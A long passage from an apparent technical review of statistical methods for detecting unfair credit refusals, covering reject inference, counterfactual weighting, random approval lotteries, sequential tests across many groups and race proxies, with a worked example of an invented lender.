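| Extrapolation with a cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman model in two steps | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

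Most standard methods make almost no difference, and some do harm. The poor result for bureau scores does not contradict Ash and Meester, who used records of actual repayment. Self-learning did bring a gain of 1.8 points, worth about $3 on an average loan of $375 if the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. It is the paper's own method and was tested on one lender, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. In simulations where 30% of the population was creditworthy, it helped only when the lender approved fewer than 20% of applicants, and the invented lender approves 76%.

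Kozodoi and colleagues found a much larger benefit from using inferred labels to evaluate models. Their method draws a random label for each refused applicant from the old scorecard's default probability, computes the model's accuracy on all applicants, and averages the results over many draws. Its estimates of AUROC were off by 0.011 on average, compared with 0.123 for evaluation on accepted applicants only. They put the benefit at up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent, but their figure of $29 on a $375 loan would be nearly 8 cents, which exceeds that maximum. The method worked better than ignoring refused applicants even when the default probabilities were very noisy.

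This is the best evidence in favour of imputed labels in monitoring. The method works because accepted applicants are much less risky than applicants in general, and roughly correct labels for rejected applicants are enough to restore the mix of risk. But the evidence concerns only how a new model performs overall. Labels drawn from the old scorecard cannot show whether that scorecard is wrong about one group.

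### A correction that the data do not identify

Bücker, van Kampen and Krämer published the best-known use of a shadow variable in credit in 2013. Their data came from a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, of which 169 defaulted. They used months at the current address as the shadow variable because it was the least significant predictor of acceptance among the bank's 13 characteristics. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) repeats the analysis and reproduces all 41 coefficients of the published acceptance model to three decimal places. He also reproduces 40 of the 41 coefficients in the final estimate, and the last is off by 0.001. He found two errors in the original data preparation, neither of which changes the conclusions.

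The problem is the shadow variable, months at the current address, which hardly predicts default. Its test statistic is 0.33, and Bücker's standard for a usable variable is 10. With a variable this weak, almost any answer fits the data, as in the example with 60% and 58%. The 2013 estimate implied that the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for an applicant who would repay than for one with the same recorded characteristics who would default. Bücker's 95% range for this figure runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, and his 99% range has no lower limit. He cautions that he has not established how often such ranges contain the true value, though the shape of the likelihood shows that the data rule out very little. He calculates that the weighted sample carries as much information as 154 equally weighted applications.

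No other characteristic would have made the analysis work. Four of the 13 might have had no effect on the bank's decisions, but none of those four predicted default well enough. Only the credit bureau score did, and it strongly influenced the decisions. Bücker then checked LendingClub's records of 1,839,397 applications from 2014 and found that none of the six characteristics there qualified either.

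Bücker proves that this is not a coincidence. A lender builds its scorecard to predict default, so the scorecard uses any characteristic that helps, and any characteristic it uses affects the decision. A characteristic that the scorecard uses only partly still violates the requirement, in proportion to how well it predicts default. The only characteristics left are those that predict default in a way the scorecard cannot represent. For example, if both very short and very long employment were risky, a scorecard with only straight-line effects could miss it. Bücker leaves open whether an analyst could recognise such a variable without already knowing how refused applicants would repay.

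He also tried setting a limit on the hidden selection instead of estimating it, much as Mansouri does with Γ. For the bank's 5,908 applications from existing customers, he allowed a good applicant to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one with the same characteristics. Of the nine scorecard coefficients that had been significant in the ordinary analysis, only the one for the worst class of bureau score kept its sign with 95% confidence.

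### Retraining on inferred outcomes

These studies test reject inference once, but lenders retrain their models regularly, and each model's decisions determine which outcomes are available to train the next. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) followed several reject inference methods through repeated retraining. Accuracy rose while recall (also called sensitivity, here the share of defaulters the model catches) collapsed. The pattern held for two machine learning methods on three real datasets.

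In the invented lender's figures, a model that predicts repayment for everyone has a recall of zero because it catches no defaults, yet its accuracy on approved loans would rise from 93.6% to 94.1% after Change 1, the model fault, simply because fewer borrowers default.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates recommend approving a small share of the applicants whom the model would refuse. Accuracy was highest when the lender approved none of them, but recall improved when it approved some. Approving 2–5% of these applicants was enough to show how severe the problem was, at almost no cost.

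### Testing a model on labels it supplied

Imputed labels depend on the assumptions of whatever produced them, which may be the same model that the monitor is using them to check. Under Change 1, the updated model predicts a default rate of 25% for the 400 group B applicants whom the lender refuses each month, but the true rate is 17.5%.

Suppose the lender tests the 25% default rate with a betting test against the alternative of 17.5%. The test's wealth starts at 1, and each default multiplies it by 0.7 and each repayment by 1.1. The test raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. With the real outcomes, this would typically happen after about 185 refused applicants, or two weeks' worth. If the lender instead draws the labels from the updated model, a quarter of them are defaults and the average multiplier is exactly 1. The chance of the test ever raising an alarm is then at most 5%, however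 many applicants are wrongly refused. The test is working correctly, but it can't detect the error because the drawn labels follow the 25% rate being tested.

Estimates of the share of creditworthy applicants refused depend just as heavily on the source of the labels:

| How the lender fills in group B's missing labels | Defaults among the 400 refused after Change 1 | Share of creditworthy refused at launch | Share after Change 1 |
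|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 70 | 29% | 63% |
| Updated model, labels by cut-off | 400 | 0% | 0% |
| Updated model, probabilities | 100 | 29% | 61% |
| Parcelling at twice the model's default rate | 200 | 21% | 51% |
| Reweighting, whole group as one band | 16 | 33% | 67% |
| Frozen copy of the launch model | 70 | 29% | 63% |

The cut-off version is the worst. Crook and Banasik set the cut-off so that the predicted number of bad payers among accepted applicants matches the actual number. The lender's refused applicants all score worse than any borrower, so any such cut-off labels all of them defaulters. The monitor then shows perfect equality of opportunity, with no creditworthy applicants refused in either group, before or after the fault.

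Reweighting shows a rise because the refusal rate rose, regardless of applicants' creditworthiness. With one band per group, it assumes that refused applicants would repay as often as borrowers do, so the estimated share of creditworthy applicants who were refused always equals the refusal rate. The lender could have calculated that rate from its approval records on the first day.

Only the frozen launch model gets Change 1 right, because the update did not affect it. If the employer's closure occurred as well as the fault, only 160 of the 200 medium-band applicants turned away each month would be creditworthy, but the launch model would still count 180.

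Labelling by cut-off does further damage if the lender retrains on the labels. In the year after the update, 2,400 medium-band applicants from group B would enter the training data as defaulters. Combined with the previous year's 2,400 real loans, of which 240 defaulted, they would give a default rate of 55% for people whose true rate is 10%, and the next model would learn this inflated rate for group B. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar risk in payment fraud. Its system learns from blocked payments as well as approved ones, but the paper advises against treating the inferred outcomes as true labels because they can pass on the bias of the old blocking rules.

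With credit bureau records, the lender could run the betting test on real outcomes. Suppose half of the 400 people borrowed elsewhere on similar terms and were typical of the rest. About 35 of those 200 would default where the model predicts 50, and one month of refusals would supply enough cases for the test. The weak point is the assumption that they are typical. If other lenders accept only the safer half, those borrowers will default less than 25% of the time even when the model is right, and the test will wrongly indicate a fault.

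## Counterfactual evaluation from varied or randomised decisions

Counterfactual evaluation estimates what would have happened under different decisions. It relies on correcting for an unrepresentative sample, which an analyst can do by knowing how likely each case was to have a recorded outcome. Nobody knows this probability for refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere.

### Weighting the cases that have outcomes

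Suppose that after Change 1, the model fault, the lender picks one in twenty of group B's refused applicants at random and gives them loans on the usual terms. In a year this produces 240 loans, and 198 of those borrowers repay. Each had a 5% chance of being picked, so each represents twenty refused applicants, and the 198 represent 3,960 creditworthy people whom the model refused. The model itself approves 2,400 low-band applicants, of whom 2,304 repay. They were certain to get loans, so each counts once. The estimated share of creditworthy applicants refused is 3,960 out of 6,264, or 63%, which matches the true figure.

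The method is called inverse-probability weighting. For each applicant, let R be 1 if the model refuses them, Z be 1 if they get a loan anyway or by approval, Y be 1 if they repay, and c be their chance of getting a loan. Then, within each group,

share of creditworthy applicants refused = sum of (R × Z × Y / c) ÷ sum of (Z × Y / c).

In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) define the same quantity for risk scores in general. They call it the counterfactual false-positive rate, which is the share of people flagged as risky by the model among those who would have a good outcome.

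The formula requires overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant has some chance of a loan, and no hidden information, which is the missing-at-random assumption of the previous section. A lottery satisfies both by design. Without it, overlap fails because c is zero for everyone the lender's model refuses. If loan officers make the decisions, the analyst has to estimate c from past approvals and cannot establish from those records that the officers knew nothing beyond what was recorded.

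Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases that have no overlap, reasoning that the decision-maker already knows what to do with them. This would defeat the lender's purpose, because it would remove the refused applicants whose creditworthiness is in doubt.

The records also have to describe approved and refused people in the same way. Mansouri found that in the LendingClub data, the loan amount for a refused applicant is the amount requested, while for a borrower it may be a figure the credit department had already reduced. Matching the two groups on loan amount would therefore compare different quantities.

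### The doubly robust estimator

The number of loans made through the lottery's 5% chance varies from about 210 to 270 a year, and plain weighting wastes information by counting each extra loan as twenty extra applicants. With this method, the lender's estimate of the default rate among refused applicants has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The doubly robust estimator starts from a prediction instead. If m is a model's predicted chance that an applicant repays, the analyst replaces Z × Y / c in the formula with

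m + (Z / c) × (Y − m).

The estimate includes a prediction for every applicant. For those who received a loan, it also includes the prediction's error, weighted up to represent all similar applicants. For the lender, this cuts the margin of error from 11 points to about 5.

The prediction can even come from the faulty model. The updated model predicts that 75% of the 400 people it refuses each month would repay. Among those given loans by lottery, 82.5% do, so the second term adds 7.5 points on average, which corrects the estimate. Reject inference lacks this advantage because it would leave the faulty model's predictions uncorrected.

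The doubly robust estimator is so named because it is right, in large samples, if either the chances of approval or the outcome predictions are right. In a lottery, the chances are known exactly. When the analyst has to estimate them, accurate predictions matter more, but information the analyst can't see can make both the estimated chances and the predictions wrong.

The estimator cannot make up for a sample that is too small. Suppose that at launch the lender's staff approve, on average, one of group B's 200 high-band applicants each month. That loan has a weight of 200. If the borrower repays, the estimated share of creditworthy applicants refused is 35%, and if the borrower defaults, it is zero. These are the limits of the range the lender gets without any assumptions, and with a single loan the doubly robust formula gives the same two results. Analysts often cap large weights, which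 reduces the estimate's variance but biases it.

Coston and colleagues tested the method on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether to investigate each call. The outcome was whether the family was the subject of another call within six months. One model was trained on all the records, including those of families whom an investigation had helped. The other was trained only on calls that staff had not investigated, to predict the risk if nobody steps in. When both were judged against the recorded outcomes, the first model looked better, and the second looked badly calibrated by race because staff investigated Black families more often and investigation lowers the risk. Under the doubly robust evaluation, the second model looked better and no longer appeared badly calibrated by race.

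Nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so the researchers looked for other evidence. The second model better predicted which children the authorities later placed outside the home, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.48. In simulated data, where the truth was known, the doubly robust evaluation came closest to it.

### How much hidden information would change the answer

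An analyst who cannot rule out hidden information can ask how much of it would overturn the conclusion. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy develop this approach in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. Like the methods described earlier, theirs limits how far refused and approved applicants may differ. Their limits can vary with the applicant's characteristics or come from other data, such as defaults on other credit products or the random assignment of cases to staff.

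They applied the method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. If the analyst ignored hidden information, the bank's credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then loosened the limit on hidden differences until the data were compatible with no disparity. They call this point the breakdown level, and the reader can judge whether hidden differences of that size are plausible.

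The invented lender can do a similar calculation. At launch, group B's share of creditworthy applicants refused would fall from 29% to group A's 17% only if its refused applicants defaulted at a rate of 63%, but the launch model predicts 25%. After Change 1, they would have to default at a rate of 90%, but the launch model predicts 17.5%. It is hard to imagine hidden information that strong, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the lender refuses a larger share of creditworthy applicants in group B. The lender has to start from the launch model's predictions, though, because the method itself requires overlap.

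### Comparing decision-makers

When several people make decisions, the more lenient ones approve some cases that stricter ones would refuse, so the outcomes of those cases can be observed. "The Selective Labels Problem" (Lakkaraju et al., 2017), which gave the problem its name, uses these differences in leniency to compare a model with human judges through a method called contraction.

Suppose a bank assigns applications to loan officers at random. The most lenient officer approves 900 of 1,000 applicants, and 90 of the borrowers default. A strict officer approves 700 of 1,000, and 56 default. To see how a model would do with 700 approvals, an analyst takes the lenient officer's 900 borrowers and drops the 200 whom the model rates as riskiest. If those 200 include 45 of the 90 defaulters, the model's approvals would have led to 45 defaults, compared with the strict officer's 56.

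The comparison is only approximate, because the model might have approved some of the 100 people whom the lenient officer refused. Rambachan and colleagues point out that contraction gives a single value when the data are consistent with a range. Contraction can also only show how a stricter rule would have performed, because it provides no information about applicants whom even the most lenient officer refused.

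Change 1 is a stricter rule, so the lender can use its earlier loans in place of the lenient officer's. Before installing the update, the lender could have run it on a past year's loans. Group B repaid 4,464 of its 4,800 loans that year. The updated model would have refused 2,160 of those 4,464 good borrowers, and none of group A's. This test costs nothing and needs no lottery. It assumes that today's applicants resemble that year's, and it would miss a fault that arises only in live use, such as a broken data feed.

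### The judges of New York

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, use differences in leniency to measure a disparity directly. Their starting point is that only one number per group is missing. In the lender's terms,

share of creditworthy applicants refused = 1 − (share of applicants approved who repay) ÷ (share of all applicants who would repay).

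After Change 1, 32% of group B's applicants get a loan and repay it. If the lender knew that 87% of the group's applicants would repay a loan, it could calculate that it refuses 1 − 0.32/0.87 = 63% of those who would repay, without knowing anything about individual refused applicants.

The researchers estimate the missing number, here the share of defendants who would miss a court date or be arrested again if released. If a "supremely lenient" judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among her defendants would be the rate for the whole group. No such judge exists, so they plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fit a line or curve, and use its value at a release rate of 100% as the estimate.

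New York suits the method because a rota assigns judges to court shifts, so within a given court and period the judge a defendant gets is close to random. The data cover 595,186 cases and 268 judges from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 76.7% of white and 69.5% of Black defendants, a gap of 6.8 points after adjusting for court and time. The most cautious estimate put the average misconduct risk at 34.6% for white and 43.6% for Black defendants, which explains part of the gap. The remaining 4.2 points, or 62% of the gap, arose because judges treated white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct differently. Using a straight line instead of a flexible curve raised this estimate from 4.2 to 5.4 points.

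Arnold and colleagues also found that adjusting for criminal history and type of charge reduced the 4.2-point disparity by 17%. Such an adjustment can hide part of a disparity, because judges' use of those characteristics is one of its causes. The lender has the same problem when it compares approval rates within the bands of a faulty model.

The weak point is the extrapolation beyond the most lenient judges. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) re-analyses the data without assuming any curve. Suppose a judge releases 90% of defendants, and 30% of all her defendants are released and go on to misconduct. If she had released everyone, the misconduct rate would have been between 30%, if none of the detained had misbehaved, and 40%, if all of them had. Because assignment is close to random, each judge's interval applies to the same population,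 so the true rate must lie in all of them. The estimated disparity is between 4.0 and 8.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 9.6. The finding that judges treated Black defendants worse therefore does not depend on the curve, although the estimated size of the disparity does.

Many methods assume that a lenient judge would release everyone whom a stricter one releases. This can fail if judges disagree about who is risky as well as about how strict to be, and tests often reject it. In the new analysis, Kolesár and colleagues prove that the assumption does not change their bounds in this setting, because a detained defendant cannot commit misconduct, so the outcome under detention is known.

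### What a single cut-off lacks

*Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System*, a 2022 study, notes that the extrapolation requires several judges, each with enough cases from the group in question. The invented lender has one model with one cut-off. This gives a single point on the graph, an approval rate of 67% for group B and a default rate of 7%, which is not enough to determine the line.

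If applications went at random to officers who approved the lowest-risk 80% or 90% of group B, the default rates among their borrowers would be 10% and 11.7%. Extending a line through those points to full approval gives an estimate of 13.3%, close to the true 13%. With officers who approved 67% and 80%, the estimate would be 14.5%, so the method depends on having an officer who approves nearly everyone.

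Such a study can also evaluate an algorithm. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, reduces the problem to four quantities: the average qualification of each group, and how closely the algorithm's recommendation tracks qualification within each group. But the paper studies bail, where human judges make the decisions and release some of the people an algorithm would detain, which reveals those people's outcomes. A lender that has automated its decisions lacks this evidence, so it has to vary some decisions deliberately.

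### Approving a few refused applicants at random

The table shows what a lottery among group B's 4,800 refusals a year would cost and reveal after Change 1. The true default rate is 17.5%, while the updated model predicts 25%. The margins of error are for 95% confidence.

| Chance of a loan | Loans in a year | Expected defaults | Default rate of the refused | Share of creditworthy refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
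| 1% | 48 | 8 | 17.5% ± 10.7 points | 60–66% |
| 2% | 96 | 17 | 17.5% ± 7.6 points | 61–65% |
| 5% | 240 | 42 | 17.5% ± 4.8 points | 62–65% |
| 10% | 480 | 84 | 17.5% ± 3.4 points | 62–64% |

Even 48 loans narrow the range in the last column from 0–68%, based on approved cases alone, to 60–66%. Most of the earlier uncertainty came from the very unlikely possibility that nearly all refused applicants would default, which a few repaid loans are enough to rule out. Showing that the model overstates these applicants' risk takes more loans, because the margin excludes the model's 25% only when the lottery is 5% or larger.

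The lottery has to be running before a fault occurs, since the lender does not know when that will be. At launch, a 5% lottery in both groups would add 288 loans a year, of which 72 would default, a 6% increase on the lender's existing 1,176 defaults a year. After Change 1, the lottery in group B grows automatically because the model refuses more people.

The lender bears the financial loss, but 42 people in group B also take on debt they fail to repay. Real costs can be much higher than in the invented example. In the random sample that Kozodoi and colleagues used, two in three borrowers fell badly behind on payments.

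The main objection is that the lender knowingly makes loans it expects to go badly. In this case, 198 of the 240 loans go to people who repay them and would otherwise have been refused. Half of the loans go to medium-band applicants, whom the lender willingly accepted before the fault and who account for only 12 of the 42 defaults. The objection is much stronger where most refused applicants would default, as they would have at the lender Kozodoi and colleagues studied. Such a lender can offer smaller loans or give the riskiest applicants a lower chance of approval, and weight the results accordingly. If it excludes those applicants, it learns nothing about them, but it may have to exclude them where the law requires lenders to check that borrowers can afford their loans.

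A lottery also treats identical applicants differently, which is another objection to it, but it gives each of them the same chance. Without it, the lender would refuse them all based on a model that nobody can check. The lender can tell applicants that it sometimes approves loans at random. The burden still falls more heavily on group B. After Change 1, a 5% lottery leads to 42 defaults in each group, although group B has fewer than half as many applicants.

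It would seem fair for the lender to promise lottery borrowers that it will write off their debts if they get into trouble. But some might then stop paying, and the loans would no longer show how refused applicants behave on ordinary terms. Deciding on write-offs later, without announcing them, avoids this problem but cannot reassure anyone who is deciding whether to borrow.

Some applicants will also turn down the loan. The lender then observes repayment only among those who accept, and if those who decline differ from them, hidden information again affects who is in the sample. The same would happen if staff quietly removed lottery winners they thought unpromising.

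### Watching the lottery continuously

A lender that checks the lottery's results every week has the repeated-testing problem again. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, solve it by combining weights with betting. Off-policy inference means estimating how one decision rule would perform from data that another rule collected. To test whether at most a share ν of group B's refused applicants would repay, the sceptic multiplies her wealth, for every refused applicant, by

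1 + λ(Z × Y / c − ν).

With a 5% lottery, Z × Y / c is 20 for a lottery borrower who repays and 0 for everybody else. Its average is the true repayment share, so the false-alarm guarantee of the earlier betting tests still holds, and the lender can build a confidence sequence in the same way.

Very large weights don't invalidate the guarantee, because the payoff can never fall below 1 − λν. Earlier intervals often depended on the largest possible weight, whereas those of Waudby-Smith and colleagues depend on how much the weighted outcomes vary. In their example, most people in a trial have a one-in-five chance of getting a new treatment, but a small high-risk group has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Most weights are then 5, but an interval built for the worst case would have to allow for 1,000.

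When predictions are added, as in the doubly robust estimator, a confident prediction about a borrower with a large weight who then defaults could push the weighted outcome far below zero and wipe out the sceptic's wealth. One solution is to cap the prediction at k/w, where w is the weight, so that the outcome never falls below −k, and to limit the bet to less than 1/(ν + k). A larger k gives narrower intervals in the long run and wider ones at the start.

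Suppose the lender tolerates a gap of up to 20 points between the groups' shares of creditworthy applicants refused. Group A's share cannot exceed 21%, whatever its refused applicants would have done, so the gap is certainly too large if group B's share is above 41%. After Change 1, that happens if more than a third of group B's refused applicants would repay. The test therefore has to reject ν = 0.33 when the true value is 0.825. With plain weighting, this takes about 230 refused applicants, of whom 11 or 12 get loans. Each applicant who loses the lottery reduces the sceptic's wealth by about 2.5%, although losing is unrelated to creditworthiness. Since every refused applicant has the same 5% chance of a loan, the lender can drop the weights and bet only on whether the lottery borrowers repay, which takes about six loans.

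Making six loans through the lottery takes nine days and their outcomes take a year, so the alarm comes a little over twelve months after the update. The monitor of approval rates raised its alarm within days, but the lottery is meant to establish whether the extra refusals were justified. Testing the model's predicted default rate of 25% takes about 185 loans, and that result would arrive after 21 months.

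The method requires that every decision it evaluates had a known, positive chance of being made, which excludes any rule that always makes the same decision for the same applicant. It allows the lottery to change over time in response to past results, and applicants to change for reasons other than earlier decisions. If a borrower approved by lottery defaults and applies again with a worse record, the estimate no longer describes what would have happened had the other rule been used from the start.

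### When randomised data help a monitor

A lottery does not improve every monitor. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared data from ordinary practice with data from randomised decisions. Their example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, so that doctors can arrange a follow-up appointment for those at risk. They built CUSUM charts for three standards:

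- The average accuracy of the model's high-risk and low-risk predictions stays above a threshold.
- The same accuracy stays above a threshold within each of several chosen groups.
- The predicted risk is not more extreme than the true risk for any kind of patient, beyond a small allowance.

For the first two standards, the charts weight patients by their chance of receiving the treatment they got, so overlap is essential. With data from ordinary practice, the hospital must also study how its doctors choose treatments before monitoring can begin. The third standard needs no weights because its chart compares each prediction with the outcome under the treatment given. Its alarms are harder to interpret, since poor calibration in one small group can trigger them.

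In simulations with a sudden change after 500 patients, the chart for the third standard was consistently the most powerful of those that handled the doctors' decisions correctly. A naive chart that ignored those decisions was sometimes the fastest to detect the change and sometimes among the slowest. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients under the treatment that doctors seldom chose, but slowed it when the change affected the treatment they often chose, because fewer patients then received that treatment.

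The lender's two changes fit this pattern. Change 2, the employer's closure, shows up among approved borrowers, so lottery loans to refused applicants add almost no information about it. Change 1 harms only refused applicants, and no chart of outcomes can measure that harm without the lottery. The lender also has an advantage over the hospital because its lottery adds loans without taking any away, so it does not slow the detection of Change 2.

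For the readmission model, Feng and colleagues favour applying the third standard to data from ordinary practice, so the hospital does not need a randomised trial. This advice does not apply to a lender with a fixed cut-off, because its decisions have no overlap. They warn that even among doctors, overlap becomes rarer as a model gets more accurate.

### Looking for a better rule

Outcomes from randomised decisions can also show whether another rule could replace the current one. The fairness–accuracy frontier is the set of trade-offs at which no rule can reduce either group's losses from wrong decisions, or the disparity between the groups, without increasing another of these quantities.

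If refused applicants may differ from approved ones in any way, Liu and colleagues can handle only one measure of loss, the number of wrong decisions, and one measure of disparity, the gap in approval rates. If there is overlap and no hidden information, their October 2026 draft allows any measure of loss and uses inverse-probability weights to estimate the frontier itself. It also gives confidence sets for the frontier and a test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The lottery meets both conditions.

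The choice of measure matters to the lender. Most applicants in every band would repay, so a count of wrong decisions favours lending to everybody. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan would not accept that. Suppose it counts a default as five times as bad as refusing a creditworthy applicant. For group B, the monthly loss is then 150 + 5 × 28 = 290 under the launch rule and 330 + 5 × 8 = 370 under the faulty rule. Group A's loss is the same under both rules, and the gap in approval rates is 13 points under the launch rule and 47 under the faulty one. The launch rule is better on two measures and equal on the third, so the faulty rule is off the frontier.

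Liu and colleagues have not yet published software or applications to real data, so it is unclear how many lottery loans such a test would need. The lender's example is easy because it has three bands and an old rule to compare with. A real credit model uses hundreds of characteristics, and a lottery that produces 240 loans a year will include few or no loans for most combinations of them.

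## Many groups, unrecorded group membership and reports from those affected

So far the lender has compared two groups and known each applicant's group. A real lender may have to watch dozens of groups, such as women over 60 or applicants from one region, and it often has no record of the characteristic that matters most.

### What fifty groups cost

If a lender tests 50 groups at the 5% level, with separate data for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92% even if it treats them all alike. The Bonferroni correction brings this risk back to 5% by testing each group at 0.1%. In a betting test, this raises the wealth threshold from 20 to 1,000. Because wealth grows by multiplication, the wait for an alarm depends on the logarithm of the threshold, which rises from 3.0 to 6.9. The lender therefore needs about 2.3 times as much evidence.

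A one-sided test with a bet of 0.5 needs about 30 pairs of applications at the lower threshold and 68 at the higher to detect a gap as large as the one after Change 1 (the model fault). The table shows how long groups of different sizes take to produce that many pairs.

| Applicants a month | Tested alone | Tested as one of 50 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 600 (group B) | 1.5 days | 3.4 days |
| 60 | 15 days | 34 days |
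| 12 | 2.5 months | 5.7 months |

A group's size affects detection time far more than the correction does. Detecting a disparity takes 50 times as long in the smallest group as in group B, whether or not the lender monitors any other groups.

The same holds for e-detectors, the change monitors built from betting tests. Suppose the lender splits group B by sex, five age bands and five regions, giving 50 subgroups that average 12 applicants a month. For group B as a whole, allowing one false alarm in ten years required a limit of 72,000, the number of pairs it supplies in that time. One subgroup supplies 1,440 pairs in ten years, and correcting for 50 subgroups multiplies this by 50, so the limit is again 72,000. A fault as severe as Change 1 in a single subgroup still takes about 120 pairs to detect, but they take ten months to arrive instead of six days. By then the lender has wrongly refused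 about 36 creditworthy people.

Without the subgroup charts, the lender would not notice a fault confined to one subgroup, because the fault widens group B's approval gap only from 13.3 to 14.0 points, within the tolerance of 15.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

The Bonferroni correction guards against even one false alarm. A team that can investigate several alarms at once may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, give a rule for doing this called e-BH. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, such as the wealth of a betting test when the analyst looks at it. The rule ranks the K groups by their e-values, finds the largest number k for which the k-th highest e-value is at least

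K / (α × k),

and flags the top k groups. With 50 groups and α at 5%, a single group still needs 1,000. If ten groups have strong evidence, 100 each is enough.

The guarantee holds no matter how the groups' data depend on one another. The lender needs this because it compares every subgroup with the same group A decisions, and because some subgroups overlap, such as "women" and "women over 60". The standard procedure for p-values has no such general guarantee. However, e-BH tends to be too cautious. According to *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024), its actual false discovery rate is often far below the target, which makes it more likely to miss real disparities.

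Charts that run indefinitely need a different guarantee. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out that if nothing ever changes and the analyst stops at the first alarm, every flagged group is a false discovery, so any chart with a finite average run length has a false discovery rate of 100%, however rare its alarms. They therefore let the permitted error grow with the expected monitoring time. For the lender's 50 subgroups, e-BH with a limit of 72,000 keeps the false discovery rate to at most 10% over a year. If ten subgroups deteriorate together, the limit for each drops to 7,200 and the wait falls from about ten months to eight.

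### Harm to a group that nobody listed

All of these methods require a list of groups. Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, study randomised experiments in which a treatment harms some participants and nobody knows beforehand which ones. In a simulated trial with 2,000 participants and one interim check, the treatment harmed a tenth of them and had no effect on the rest. A standard stopping test on all participants together stopped the trial less than 20% of the time, even when the harm was as large as one standard deviation of the outcome.

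The CLASH method has two stages. In the first, a machine-learning model estimates how the treatment affects each participant, using only other people's outcomes. If the model also used the participant's own outcome, people who had bad outcomes by chance would look like a harmed group. In the second stage, the analyst runs an ordinary stopping test, weighting each participant by the estimated probability that the treatment harms them.

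Adam and colleagues tried CLASH on a technology company's experiment with a software update, which covered 500,000 users in eight regions. The update made the user experience much worse in one region, slightly worse in three and better in two. With a check after every 20,000 users, the ordinary test stopped after 60,000 users and CLASH after 40,000, as early as a test designed with knowledge of which region was worst hit. In 1,000 random reorderings of the data, CLASH stopped at the same check as that test 63% of the time. The theory behind its control of false alarms assumes large samples, and it performed poorly in simulations with only 200 participants or with 500 recorded characteristics.

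The lender could have used CLASH if it had first used the updated model on a random half of its applications. Approvals are known at once, and the search should have found medium-band applicants in group B, although nobody had listed them as a group. But the search can find only groups defined by recorded characteristics, and the lender may not have recorded who belongs to group B.

### When nobody records the group

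American lenders generally may not ask applicants about race except for mortgages, as Xin, Hooker and Huang explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026). A separate law requires mortgage lenders to collect and report it. Small-business lending will become another exception. Mayer Brown's *CFPB Issues Final Section 1071 Rule on Small Business Lending Data Collection* (2026) describes a federal rule of May 2026 that requires lenders to report data on their lending to women-owned, minority-owned and small businesses. Collection starts in January 2028, according to *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Group data can also arrive late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) examines how delays in recording patients' race affect assessments of disparities in health care.

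Where the data are missing, analysts use a proxy, an estimate of group membership from other information. The best known is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which American regulators have used in fair-lending cases. It combines a person's surname s and address area g into a probability of belonging to each racial group r:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups).

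Suppose that 30% of people with the applicant's surname belong to group B and the rest to group A, and that group B members are four times as likely as group A members to live in the applicant's area. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is then (0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1), or about 63%.

The formula assumes that within a racial group, surname and address are unrelated. Xin and colleagues note that this often fails, for example because relatives with the same surname live near each other. In *STRATA* (2025), BISG assigned 15.1% of people in Florida voter records to the wrong group and almost never identified anyone in the "Other" category.

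### How proxies distort the gap

Assigning each applicant to a group when the probability passes a cut-off can greatly overstate the gap between groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70 people are from group A and 30 from group B, and refuses everyone in a poor one, where 30 are from group A and 70 from group B. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. If the analyst assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood, the rates become 100% and 0%, and the measured gap is 100 points. The errors are linked to the lender's decisions, because the group B people whom the proxy misplaces are exactly those who got loans.

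Chen and colleagues propose counting each person fractionally instead, so that someone with a 30% probability of belonging to group B counts as 0.3 of a group B applicant. In the example this gives the correct gap of 40 points, since the lender treats neighbours alike. If the lender favoured group A applicants over their group B neighbours, the weighted gap would be too small. In about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which the true race was known and the proxy used only the address, cut-offs overstated the disparities and weighting understated them. The size of the overstatement depended on the cut-off, and raising it from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left unclassified from 6.5% to 63%.

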